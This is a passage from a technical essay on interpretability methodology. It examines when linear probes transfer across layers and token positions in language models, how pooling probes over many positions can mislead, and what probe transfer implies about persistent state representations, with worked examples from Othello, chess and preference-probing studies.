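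A good probe score between layers is weaker evidence than the same score between token positions. It does show a stable format, but the architecture produces that stability by default. A probe carries over from the token "shelf" to the token "plant" only if the network writes the state a second time in a similar direction.

Comparing layers is at least fair, because they all share one set of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the network's behaviour only if one also rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A single layer therefore can't have its own coordinate system the way two separately trained networks do.

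### How copying fails

Copying can fail in several ways. Suppose that just after layer 4 the probe's readings $w\cdot x$ average 3.5 for drawer stories and 6.5 for shelf stories, with noise of size 1, and that the probe's threshold is 5, halfway between the averages. The table shows how the probe performs just after layer 6, depending on what layers 5 and 6 add.

| What layers 5 and 6 add | Frozen AUC | Frozen accuracy | Local AUC |
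|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing along $w$ | 0.98 | 93% | 0.98 |
| The same 4 units along $w$ for every story | 0.98 | 50% | 0.98 |
| A second copy of the whole vector, which doubles it | 0.98 | 58% | 0.98 |
| The negative of 90% of the state's code | 0.58 | 56% | 0.58 |
| The same negative, plus a new code 3 units long in a perpendicular direction | 0.58 | 56% | 0.98 |
| Variation of size 30 in a coordinate that has a weight of 0.1 in the probe | 0.75 | 68% | 0.98 |

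A change of scale lowers the frozen probe's accuracy just as a shift does. Such changes are normal in transformers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes that the stream's magnitude grows with depth, so vectors from different layers don't share a scale. When the layers erase the code, the frozen probe scores the same whether or not they write a new one, and only the local probe can distinguish the two cases.

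In the last row, the code hasn't moved. With limited training data, a probe gives small arbitrary weights to coordinates that carry no information. These weights do no harm at layer 4, where the extra coordinate hardly varies, but after layer 6 the frozen probe's output is mostly noise from that coordinate. A local probe learns to ignore it, so from the scores alone the code appears to have turned. An experimenter should therefore remove the few coordinates with the most variance and check whether the frozen probe recovers.

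### Early to late, and late to early

The layers in between may also add to the state's code without removing anything. Let $\delta$ be the vector between the centres of the two kinds of story at the early layer, and suppose these layers add a perpendicular difference $\gamma$, so that the difference at the late layer is $\delta + \gamma$. If $\delta$ is 2 units long and $\gamma$ is 6, with noise of size 1 in every direction, the AUCs are as follows.

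| Trained at | Tested at the early layer | Tested at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Late layer | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Transfer between layers can show the same asymmetry as transfer between "plant" and "shelf", but in a residual stream it is more likely to run in one direction, because the late layer tends to contain the early layer's code plus something more.

Testing an early-layer probe on a later layer therefore shows whether the early code survives, and testing a late-layer probe on an earlier layer shows whether the finished code was already in place. If the late probe fails at the early layer and a probe trained there also fails, the network probably hasn't computed the state yet, as with the sharp change at layer 4 in the Sudoku model.

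An early probe may also be detecting a correlate of the state, such as the word "shelf". If the stream retains information about the word, the probe will score about as well at every later layer. A moderate score that stays level along a row is therefore consistent with a copied correlate.

Tang and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.1-70B processes changes to an entity's state in parallel. They used local probes for the entity's earlier states as well as its final one, and the earlier states did not become readable at earlier layers. If early layers held earlier states of a story and later layers held updated ones, a late probe tested at an early layer might read an out-of-date answer.

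### How much do layers overwrite?

Elhage and colleagues expected some erasure, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons to write to it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer language model. They measured how much of a vector $b$, which one component wrote, remains in a later vector $a$:

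$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

This projection ratio is 1 if all of $b$ remains and 0 if none of it does. For the output of one attention head in the model's first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, but the attention heads of the third layer reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first head's output. When the experimenters hid the first head's output from those heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the erasure depended on the heads reading that output. This is one head in one small model, but it's enough to show that copying can't be assumed.

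Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's addition with the existing stream in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. The layers in the first half made sizeable additions, and after the first few layers these tended to point against the stream, suggesting erasure. Around the middle, the additions became much smaller relative to the stream and began to point in its direction. They grew again in the last few layers.

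Copying should therefore be most reliable from the middle of a network until shortly before the end. But the comparison is with the whole vector, so a layer that mostly strengthens the stream could still erase the code for a single state, such as where the key is. Csordás and colleagues also note that their measure misses new features that a layer writes while it erases or strengthens old ones.

### Drift and the tuned lens

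The best-known transfer matrix between layers comes from work on reading a language model's next-word prediction from its middle layers. An older method, the logit lens, applies the network's last step, the unembedding, to a middle layer's activation. The unembedding turns a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, so the logit lens is in effect a frozen probe from the end of the network. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the most recent input word.

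Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, blamed representational drift, meaning that a network may represent the same feature differently at different layers. They added a learned map for each layer,

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\,x + b_l),$$

and trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the output matched the network's own final prediction. They then applied the map from one layer at all the others in Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of open language models. Their transfer penalty is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a prediction gives to the words that actually follow. Penalties were low overall, and lowest between neighbouring layers.

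To see what the transfer penalties depend on, the researchers computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Layer 4 introduces two outlier coordinates that dominate these matrices. Without them, the matrices become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. The rank correlation between transfer penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78, so maps tended to transfer worse between layers with less similar covariance.

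That correlation doesn't show that drifting covariance causes the failures. Both increase with the distance between layers, and distant layers differ in many other ways. A covariance matrix also mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, which may have little to do with a particular state.

Maps trained at a layer with the outlier coordinates and tested at a layer without them had a higher penalty than maps transferred in the opposite direction. The last row of the earlier table shows the reverse, with the probe from the clean layer failing. A map can learn to depend on an outlier coordinate or be disturbed by one, so the direction of the asymmetry isn't enough to identify the problem.

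Some of the asymmetry may come from the penalty, which subtracts the map's loss at the layer where it was trained. Unlike the transfer gap, the penalty therefore also rises when the next word is harder to predict from the test layer. Predictions improve with depth, so this raises the penalty more for late-to-early transfer than for early-to-late transfer.

The tuned lens decodes predictions about the next word, not the state of a world. At "plant", the key's location may hardly affect the next word, in which case the lens could transfer perfectly even if the model's encoding of that location changed at every layer.

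### Directions that turn without disappearing

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a later paper, follows the directions of 17 concepts through the layers of 29 language models. It estimates each direction by subtracting the average activation for one kind of example from the average for its counterpart. To measure sampling error, it splits the examples in half and compares the two estimates at the same layer. In the seven models where it does this, the two estimates have an average cosine of 0.970, an angle of about 14 degrees. The directions turn much more than this as the network assembles a concept. The amount of turning depends partly on how the method divides the network into regions, because a direction has less room to turn in a narrow region.

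*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports something similar for directions that steer a model's behaviour. Averaging such a direction over many layers combined nearly perpendicular vectors. One exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. Pairs of directions rotated together from layer to layer, so the angle between them at the same layer changed much less than either direction did.

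A state's direction can turn between layers without erasing the early code. In the example with $\delta$ and $\gamma$, the direction turns by 72 degrees between the two layers, but the projection ratio of the late difference onto the early one is exactly 1. The early code is still fully present, and the early probe works as well as before. A low cosine between layers is therefore poor evidence that a frozen probe will fail.

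The same reasoning may explain an apparent conflict with *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which cites a finding that most features from sparse autoencoders change little from layer to layer. If a concept combines several features and the network adds some of them in later layers, the concept's direction changes even though each feature's direction stays the same.

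The easiest case for copying is information that the current token supplies. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to identify numbers from the activations of a small Llama model and found that they transferred very well between layers, except at the first and last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when it was in the middle of the network. Since a number's identity is available from the input embedding, a network can produce this result by encoding the number early and keeping that code unchanged. The key's place at "plant" is different, because attention first has to bring that information there.

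### Two blocks of layers for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, compared the directions and predictions of linear probes across layers. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks. From its choices among 6,000 tasks, they computed a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model tends to pick it. They trained the probes to predict this utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and measured utilities on new tasks.

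Local probes reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau over layers 26 to 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32, then declined slowly up to layer 59, near the top of the network. The curve shows no sign of a sudden change of code.

The probes' directions fall into two groups by cosine similarity. Directions from layers 2 to 17 are loosely aligned with one another, and so are directions from layers 29 to 59, where the cosine is at least 0.5 for any pair and at least 0.8 for neighbours. The cosine between directions from different groups is close to zero. Predictions follow the same pattern. Among layers from about 26 on, a probe trained at one layer does nearly as well at another as the probe trained there, while probes moved between early and late layers do poorly.

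The predictions in the late group are more stable than the cosines suggest. If the code itself turned by 60 degrees, with equal noise in all directions, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.55. The matrix shows no such drop. A likely reason is that a probe's direction depends on the noise as well as the code. For two classes with the same noise, the best linear probe has the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

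where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the covariance drifts, as it did in Pythia, local probes will point in different directions even if $\delta$ stays the same. An experimenter who wants to know whether the code turned should compare the differences between class averages, and one who wants to know whether a readout transfers should run the transfer test.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference direction is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That fits the late layers, which make up a little over half of the total, but the early layers are harder to explain. If later layers simply copied the signal forward, a probe from layer 2 would keep its correlation of 0.6 in all of them, and it doesn't. Later layers must have erased what the probe was detecting or added enough other variation to obscure it. The early signal may also have been the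 topic of the task rather than the model's preference, in which case preserving it would be less useful to the network.

### A reversal in Greek word order

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) report in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* that a code reverses between layers. Greek uses case endings to mark who did what, so a clause can put the verb before the subject ("Saw Anna the dog") without changing its meaning. The researchers gave 128 sentences to Llama-Krikri-8B, a language model for Greek and English, and trained probes to distinguish the usual word order from the verb-first order.

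Probes trained on layers from about 5 to 19 transferred well to the other layers in that range. Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUC was significantly below 0.5 over a run of early layers. On those layers, it labelled almost every clause as usual (99.3% of the verb-first clauses and 98.0% of the usual ones), so its accuracy was 49.3%. The signs of the local probes' weights also reversed at around layer 22. The patterns were similar in two other Greek-tuned models and on a set of 1,024 sentences.

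They take the 99.3% as evidence that late layers recode sentences towards the usual order. But a shift in the scores between early and late layers could also produce this figure, by making the probe give nearly every sentence the same label. The below-chance AUC is better evidence of a reversal.

However, the reversal may not be in a direction in the residual stream, because the probes read only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each sentence's activations after the word that opens the clause. Of these, only the mean is a linear function of the stream, so the equation for $s_m$ doesn't apply to the others. Variance can be higher for one sentence type at layer 10 and for the other at layer 25 because of content unrelated to how the network encodes word order. The training set also complicates the result because it combines two layers from before the reversal with about ten from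 after it, some of which barely distinguish the sentences.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) faces a similar problem. Its early-layer probes, which predict whether a model will answer correctly, have error rates above 50% at late layers. The paper treats this as a sign of reversal but warns that a shift in the activations could contribute. If the two classes aren't equally common, a shift alone can push the error above 50% by making the probe always give the rarer answer.

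### What a layer matrix needs beside it

A transfer matrix between layers needs the local scores, like any other transfer matrix. The equation for $s_m$ also gives a copy baseline. If the layers in between write nothing along $w$, or add the same amount for every example, the frozen probe has the same AUC at the new layer as at the layer where it was trained. The test for copying therefore compares AUCs along a row of the matrix, while the transfer gap compares them down a column. If a frozen probe's AUC rises from 0.85 at layer 4 to 0.95 at layer 6, the layers in between made the classes easier to separate along $w$, by strengthening the code or removing noise.

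An AUC that stays level is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, because a layer might erase the code and another write it back. To check, the experimenter can split the signal into the contributions of separate layers:

$$w\cdot\delta_m = w\cdot\delta_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} w\cdot\Delta F_k.$$

Here $\Delta F_k$ is the difference between layer $k$'s average output for the two values of the state. If the signal is 3 units at both layers and every term in the sum is near zero, the later probe is reading a copy of the earlier layer's signal. If one term is −2.8 and another is +2.8, the network removed the signal and rebuilt it in the same direction, which is much better evidence that its layers share a format.

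Normalization affects what the test measures. Using raw vectors tests whether the same quantity remains in the stream. Rescaling each vector to a common length comes closer to what later layers receive, since they read a normalized copy, and prevents growth in the stream from making the probe's threshold inaccurate. As the stream grows, a state of fixed size takes up a shrinking share of that copy, so it may affect later layers less and less even while a probe reads it perfectly. Experimenters should report which version the matrix uses, and preferably give results for both.

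Testing whether the network uses the state at the new layer requires an intervention there. Nanda, for example, changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves by intervening at layer 4 with directions from layer 6. Gilg and colleagues found that the effect of an intervention depends on the layer. They ran Gemma on the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activation at the token that ends the user's message into the original run, and checked whether the model switched tasks. Copying at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, switched more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35. Yet probes could still read the preference at layer 59. For this choice, later computation appears not to use the state that remains in the top layers.

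The same may hold more widely for information that a network has to carry forward in a text. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference to them, except for a few layers at the very top. A probe that transfers perfectly among the other second-half layers may be reading a state that matters only for the next word.

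Copying a whole activation also doesn't show that the probe's direction causes the effect. Pushing the activations at the task descriptions along the preference direction at layer 23 raised how often Gemma chose the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%, but deleting the direction from every token left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. The direction can therefore control the choice, but the model doesn't need it to choose. In a small pilot on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's correlation was even higher, at 0.946, but pushing along its direction shifted the choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma.

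## What happens when one probe is trained on many positions at once

Instead of moving a probe between positions, an experimenter can train one probe on activations from many positions. This pooled probe gets many training examples from each text and uses one set of weights instead of a separate set for every position. However, its score doesn't settle whether the format is stable. The state may be encoded differently across positions even if the probe can read it at all of them, and it may be strongly encoded at positions where the probe fails.

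### How pooling can hide a clean code

Suppose a state $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the network adds $p_t\,y\,k\,u$ to the activation at position $t$. As before, $u$ has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and $k$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The sign $p_t$ is $+1$ at a fraction $f$ of positions and $-1$ at the rest. A local probe is right with probability $\Phi(k)$ at every position, which is 98% for $k = 2$.

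A pooled probe learns from the averages over all positions. For $y = +1$, the average activation is

$$f\,k\,u + (1-f)(-k\,u) = (2f-1)\,k\,u,$$

and for $y = -1$ it is the negative of this. The difference between the class averages is therefore

$$2(2f-1)\,k\,u.$$

If the direction reverses at half the positions, $f = 0.5$ and the difference is zero. This is why the first linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed.

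If 60% of positions point one way, the difference is $0.4\,k\,u$, so the pooled probe still finds the direction $u$. It is then right at the majority positions and wrong at the others:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.6\,\Phi(k) + 0.4\,\Phi(-k).$$

For $k = 2$, the probe's average accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.977 + 0.4 \times 0.023 \approx 0.60$. The probe is right 98% of the time at six positions out of ten and 2% of the time at the other four, but an experimenter who sees only the average might conclude that the network barely tracks the state.

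A shift in probe scores between positions can also lower pooled performance, even when it is measured by AUC. Suppose two positions share a direction with $k = 2$, but every score at the second is 10 units higher for reasons unrelated to the state. The AUC is 0.998 at each position. When both positions are pooled, a quarter of the comparisons are between a positive example from the first position and a negative one from the second. The negative example scores higher in nearly all of these, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. A linear probe can subtract the shift only if another direction in the vector indicates the position.

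### How pooling can succeed without a shared code

Now suppose that the network writes the state along a different direction at each of $T$ positions, and that all these directions are perpendicular. The activation at position $t$ is

$$x = y\,k\,u_t + \varepsilon, \qquad u_s\cdot u_t = 0 \ \text{ for } s \neq t,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. A probe trained at position $s$ has the direction $u_s$. At another position $t$ its score is

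$$u_s\cdot x = y\,k\,(u_s\cdot u_t) + u_s\cdot\varepsilon = u_s\cdot\varepsilon,$$

which is pure noise. Every entry of the transfer matrix off the diagonal is at chance.

For the pooled probe, the average activation over all positions is $\frac{k}{T}\sum_s u_s$ for $y = +1$ and the negative of that for $y = -1$. The probe therefore points along the sum of the $T$ directions. The squared length of that sum is

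$$\Big\lVert \sum_s u_s \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_s\sum_t u_s\cdot u_t = T,$$

because only the $T$ terms with $s = t$ survive, and each equals 1. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_s u_s.$$

At position $t$, its score is

$$w\cdot x = \frac{y\,k}{\sqrt T}\sum_s u_s\cdot u_t + w\cdot\varepsilon = \frac{y\,k}{\sqrt T} + w\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Since $w$ has length 1, the noise term has size 1, and

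$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

For $k = 4$, the pooled probe reads the state correctly about 98% of the time at each of 4 positions, even though the positions have no code in common. Its accuracy falls to about 84% with 16 positions and 69% with 64.

The probe in effect combines $T$ separate detectors into one direction. With four positions, that direction is 60 degrees from each position's code, and a signal of $k = 4$ is still strong enough to detect at that angle. No other direction would do better at its worst position, because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular ones can't add up to more than 1.

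A network has limited room to store the same state in a different perpendicular direction at each position. Othello-GPT would need 3,840 perpendicular directions to give each of 64 squares its own direction at each of 60 moves, but its residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Perpendicular directions are more plausible when a network tracks a few states over a few kinds of token, such as the noun, the verb and the full stop.

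### Three ways of using many tokens

"Pooling" refers to more than one practice in the probing literature, and the choice changes what happens to a code that flips.

In the first practice, which both calculations assume, every token is a separate training example with its own label. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains Othello-GPT probes this way, averaging the loss over the individual tokens' vectors.

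In the second, the experimenter averages the activations over several tokens and trains the probe on the averages. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each prompt before training a probe to detect harmful requests. Others train on single tokens and average the scores afterwards, as in one method in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). At test time, a linear probe gives the same result whether the activations or the scores are averaged, because the average of $w\cdot x_t + b$ over the tokens equals $w\cdot\bar x + b$, where $\bar x$ is the average activation.

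In the third, the experimenter trains at one chosen token, usually the last. If the texts differ in length, the last token falls at an odd position in some and an even position in others. A code that flips sign with every token would then cancel out across the training set, even though each text contributes only one vector.

The table gives the accuracy of each practice for $k = 2$ and ten tokens, with plentiful training data and noise that is independent between tokens. The experimenter tests each probe on the same kind of vector it was trained on.

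| Code across the ten tokens | Each token an example | Average of the ten tokens | One chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction throughout | 98% | about 100% | 98% |
| Reversed at five tokens | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Reversed at four tokens | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Ten perpendicular directions | 74% | 98% | 98% |

When four of the ten tokens are reversed, averaging leaves only $6 - 4 = 2$ tokens' worth of signal, or 0.4 units. But it shrinks the noise to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.26 and the probe is right 90% of the time. With perpendicular directions, averaging reduces signal and noise by the same factor, and the probe does as well as a local one. Averaging can therefore give high scores for very different codes. The last column is the same in every row because a score at one token gives no information about the others.

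Real noise is not independent between tokens because the topic of a text affects all of them, so averaging helps less than the table suggests. Averaging also requires a label that stays the same across all the averaged tokens, so it works for "this request is harmful" but not for the colour of a disc that flips every few moves.

### What published comparisons measure

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of ways to reduce a passage to one vector. It tested 19 methods with three language models on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone, hedging and toxicity. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. The best method, a window-based scheme, reached a mean AUC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. The gap was wider, between 0.042 and 0.113, on the six properties that were neither easy nor nearly impossible to detect. All 19 methods produce the single vector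 before training, so *PoolBench* does not test training a probe on each token as a separate example.

Smaller studies disagree on which method works best. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the last-token probe consistently performed poorly, and the paper notes that the label often depends on every token of the conversation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum over tokens best for social and governance content. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averages over the last few tokens often matched the last token on one dataset and often fell behind it on another. These rankings probably depend mostly on where in a text the evidence lies. The maximum works better for a property that a few words reveal, and methods that read the whole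 conversation work better for one that builds up over it. The rankings aren't evidence about whether different tokens encode the property in the same way.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes closest to a transfer test. It applied a direction estimated at the last token to every token and kept the highest score in each text. This did worse than scoring the last token alone, and the paper concludes that the direction doesn't transfer to scoring every token. The result is only weak evidence that the code differs between tokens, because a single token that scores high for an unrelated reason can determine the maximum. The paper also notes that it never estimated a direction from all the positions, so it's unknown whether a pooled direction would have done better.

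Some probes learn how much weight to give each token. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which probed small models trained on children's stories, found that plain averaging performed poorly and that learned weights often settled on a single token, which made the pooled probe a probe for one position. These weights are always positive, so they can't correct for a code that flips direction at some tokens, but they can ignore the tokens where it is reversed. The probe would then score well without revealing the flip.

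*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced the activations in one part of a robot controller's network with approximate reconstructions. Reconstructing each token's activations separately gave the robot an average success rate of 83.6% on simulated tasks, compared with 93.8% without any replacement. Averaging over the tokens first and copying the result back to every position reduced the success rate to 8.9%. Averaging evidently discarded differences between positions that later layers relied on. It did little harm in the late layers of another part of the network, where the activations hardly vary by position.

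### Where chess studies read the board

The choice of positions can matter a lot in chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character. The board is not well defined at many of these characters. For example, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that the move is only half written at the "f" in "Nf3", and reads the board only at the full stops.

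*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), an earlier blog post on the same project, describes the two sets of positions Karvonen used. One set of 64 probes, one per square, read the activations at every full stop, where White is about to move. A second set read them at every other space, where Black is about to move. Each probe chose between 13 answers, one for an empty square and one for each of the six kinds of piece in either colour. The best set was right on 99.6% of squares in a 16-layer network and 99.1% in an 8-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. In the blog post, a linear probe trained on every move with the labels "white" and "black" reached 86%.

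Karvonen concluded that the network records pieces as "mine" and "theirs". The 99.6% accuracy isn't evidence for this, because that probe saw only positions where White is about to move, and there "mine" and "white" are the same label. The evidence is the drop to 86%. A reversed code could cause that drop, but two unrelated codes would also lower a pooled probe's accuracy, though probably by less. In the perpendicular model, a pooled probe still reaches about 95% when each of the two codes can be read with 99% accuracy, although that model has two possible answers and Karvonen's probes had 13. Applying the probes trained on White's moves to Black's moves, with the colours swapped, would test the conclusion directly, as Nanda did for Othello.

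The kind of pooling that failed in Othello-GPT has worked in a later chess network. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained one probe to read the board at the last token of each move, for both players together, and kept the absolute labels. The probe was right on 97.0% of squares in a network trained on 16 million human games. Such networks may record absolute colour, or they may use two different codes that are strong enough for one probe to combine. Accuracy averaged over both players' moves can't distinguish these explanations.

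In half of their networks, Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe together with the network, which raised the probe's accuracy to between 97.9% and 100%. A pooled probe's success means even less in these networks, because joint training rewards them for encoding the board in a form that one probe can read at the end of every move. It also made their play hardly any more reliable.

### Checks on a pooled probe

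The easiest check is to report the pooled probe's score at each position separately. The code that looked 60% readable would then separate into scores of 98% and 2%, and the shifted scores into two AUCs of 0.998. Balogh and Jelasity's scores by move number show a different problem. Late in a game most squares are empty, so a probe can get most of the board right while it gets worse at recognizing pieces. They therefore also reported accuracy on only the squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as holding one. For a network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe was right on 84.2% of all squares but only 60.1% of these.

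A second check is to leave whole positions out of the training set. In the perpendicular example, a probe trained on every position but one has no component along the direction that the omitted position uses, so it scores 50% there. If all positions share a code, leaving one out doesn't lower the probe's accuracy on that position. Researchers did the same with layers when they trained the number probes on all layers but one and tested them on the omitted layer. Tsatsos used a similar test for probes that detect harmful requests. The prompts came in pairs of types that share alarming words, such as killing a process and killing a person, and the test always used a pair that the probe hadn't seen. As in any transfer test, the test texts should be new too.

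Testing on one left-out position at a time can still miss a slow change in the code. Suppose the code turns 10 degrees per position, from 0 degrees at the first position to 90 at the tenth, with $k = 2$. A probe trained at the first position is at chance at the tenth. A probe trained on all ten positions settles at 45 degrees and is right at least 92% of the time at every position. If any single position is left out, the probe is still at least about 90% accurate there, because the neighbouring positions have similar codes. But a probe trained on the first five positions is about 75% accurate at the tenth. It's better to leave out a run of positions, or all the tokens of one kind.

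A third check compares the pooled probe with local probes and with probes frozen at one position. The table gives accuracies for $k = 2$, with the pooled probe trained on 16 positions. In the "partly shared" row, half of each code's squared length lies along a direction common to all positions, so any two codes are 60 degrees apart.

| Code | Local probe | Pooled, training positions | Pooled, new position | Frozen from one position |
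|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Partly shared | 98% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Perpendicular | 98% | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed at half the positions | 98% | 50% | 50% | 98% or 2% |

The pooled column alone can't distinguish a weak shared code from strong perpendicular codes, since a shared code with $k = 0.5$ would also give 69%. The local score separates these two cases, and the last two columns separate the others.

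Balancing the two labels at every position keeps a pooled probe from using position as a shortcut. Suppose the state is $+1$ in 20% of texts at an early position and 80% at a late one. A probe that detects only the position has a pooled accuracy of 80% and a pooled AUC of 0.80, but an AUC of 0.5 at each position. A few positions with unusual activations can also distort the fit. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) leaves Othello-GPT's first position out of its measurements of how activations change during a game, because the activation vector there has such a large norm.

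If the frozen probes score far below chance at some positions, it's worth trying new labels, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello network and found that the same relabelling improved pooled linear probes at all eight layers. The experimenter should state the relabelling rule as a function of something known, such as whose turn it is, and test it at positions not used to choose it.

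### When pooling is the better choice

There are two main arguments for pooling. The first is that it provides more data. Suppose that an experimenter has 128 texts, a stream of 512 dimensions and a shared code with $k = 2$, and takes the difference between class averages as the probe's direction. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about

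$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + d/n}}.$$

At one position, $d/n = 4$, the cosine is 0.71 and the probe is right about 92% of the time. Pooling 16 positions gives 2,048 examples, a cosine of 0.97 and an accuracy of about 97%, though the real gain is smaller because positions in the same text have related noise. The benefit depends on the positions sharing a code, because if their codes are perpendicular, the extra examples describe other directions. Pooled and local probes should also be compared using the same number of training examples, since a pooled probe can otherwise win just because it had more data.

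A direction that works at every training position can still fail at a new one. In the perpendicular example, the probe works at all four training positions by adding up four signals, each specific to one position, and it fails at a fifth. So the second argument, that such a direction must be robust because it can't rely on the quirks of any one position, is false as a general claim.

The argument holds when the codes share a component. In the "partly shared" case, the position-specific parts point in different directions and mostly average out, while the common part adds up. The pooled direction reaches 91% at a new position, compared with 84% for a probe trained at a single position and then frozen. Pooling can also keep a probe from relying on a correlate that holds in only some of the training data, which is why Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts when they trained their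 factuality probe. But a mixed training set can also include examples from both sides of a reversal, as the Greek word-order probe's did.

Whether it is reasonable to train one probe on many positions depends on what the probe is for. If the goal is to detect harmful requests at the same kinds of token used in training, the probe only needs to score well on new texts at those tokens, whether it has found one code or four. Claiming that the network has a single code requires a good score at positions left out of training.

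## What a successful transfer shows about persistence

Suppose that a probe for "the key is on the shelf", trained at the word "shelf", works just as well at "plant" a sentence later. It is tempting to conclude that the network stored the key's place at "shelf" and kept it until "plant". A persistent representation is a state that a network stores and carries forward in this way, instead of working it out afresh at each position. The argument from transfer to persistence has four steps:

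1. At the later position, the frozen probe scores as well as a local probe.
2. What it reads there is the state, and not something that merely accompanies the state.
3. So the network records the state along the same direction at both positions.
4. So the network carried the state from the earlier position to the later one.

The transfer matrix shows whether the probe's scores match across token positions and layers. If they do, and the probe reads the state, then those positions and layers share a direction for the state, although a high score can hide some rotation. Most of the doubt is about what the probe reads and whether a shared direction means that the state is stored.

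### Labels that are out of date but mostly right

A frozen probe can match the local probe's score while reading an earlier state. Suppose that 90% of the squares on a game board don't change between two moves, and that at some layer the vector at the later move still holds the earlier board, because the network hasn't applied the new move yet. A frozen probe that reads this old board perfectly is correct on 90% of the squares of the new one. A local probe trained at the later move has only the old board to read, so it also scores 90%. The transfer gap is zero even though neither probe has read the current state.

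If a share $c$ of the items changed, the overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,A_{\text{changed}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{unchanged}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on each group. With $c = 0.1$ and a two-valued state, very different readouts can have the same overall score.

| What the probe reads | All squares | Changed squares | Unchanged squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current board, with 10% errors everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |
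| The old board, with no errors | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Only the latest change, with guesses elsewhere | 55% | 100% | 50% |

Scoring only the items whose state changed solves this, because a probe that reads the old state gets all of them wrong. The last row shows why the score on unchanged items is still worth reporting. The current token often reveals what has just changed, as "shelf" does in the key story, so it's better to test a few tokens later, for example at "plant".

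The problem is severe in Sudoku, where each placement changes only 3 of the 243 labels that Kniazev and Fijalkow probed, so a readout that is one placement out of date still gets about 98.8% of them right. If the AUC is computed over all 243 labels, this readout scores 0.98 after the first placement in a puzzle with 27 clues, and 0.99 after 27 placements. By then, a readout that stopped updating after the clues would have fallen to 0.75. The measured AUC of about 1.0 therefore rules out a record that never changes, but is weak evidence against one that lags by a single placement.

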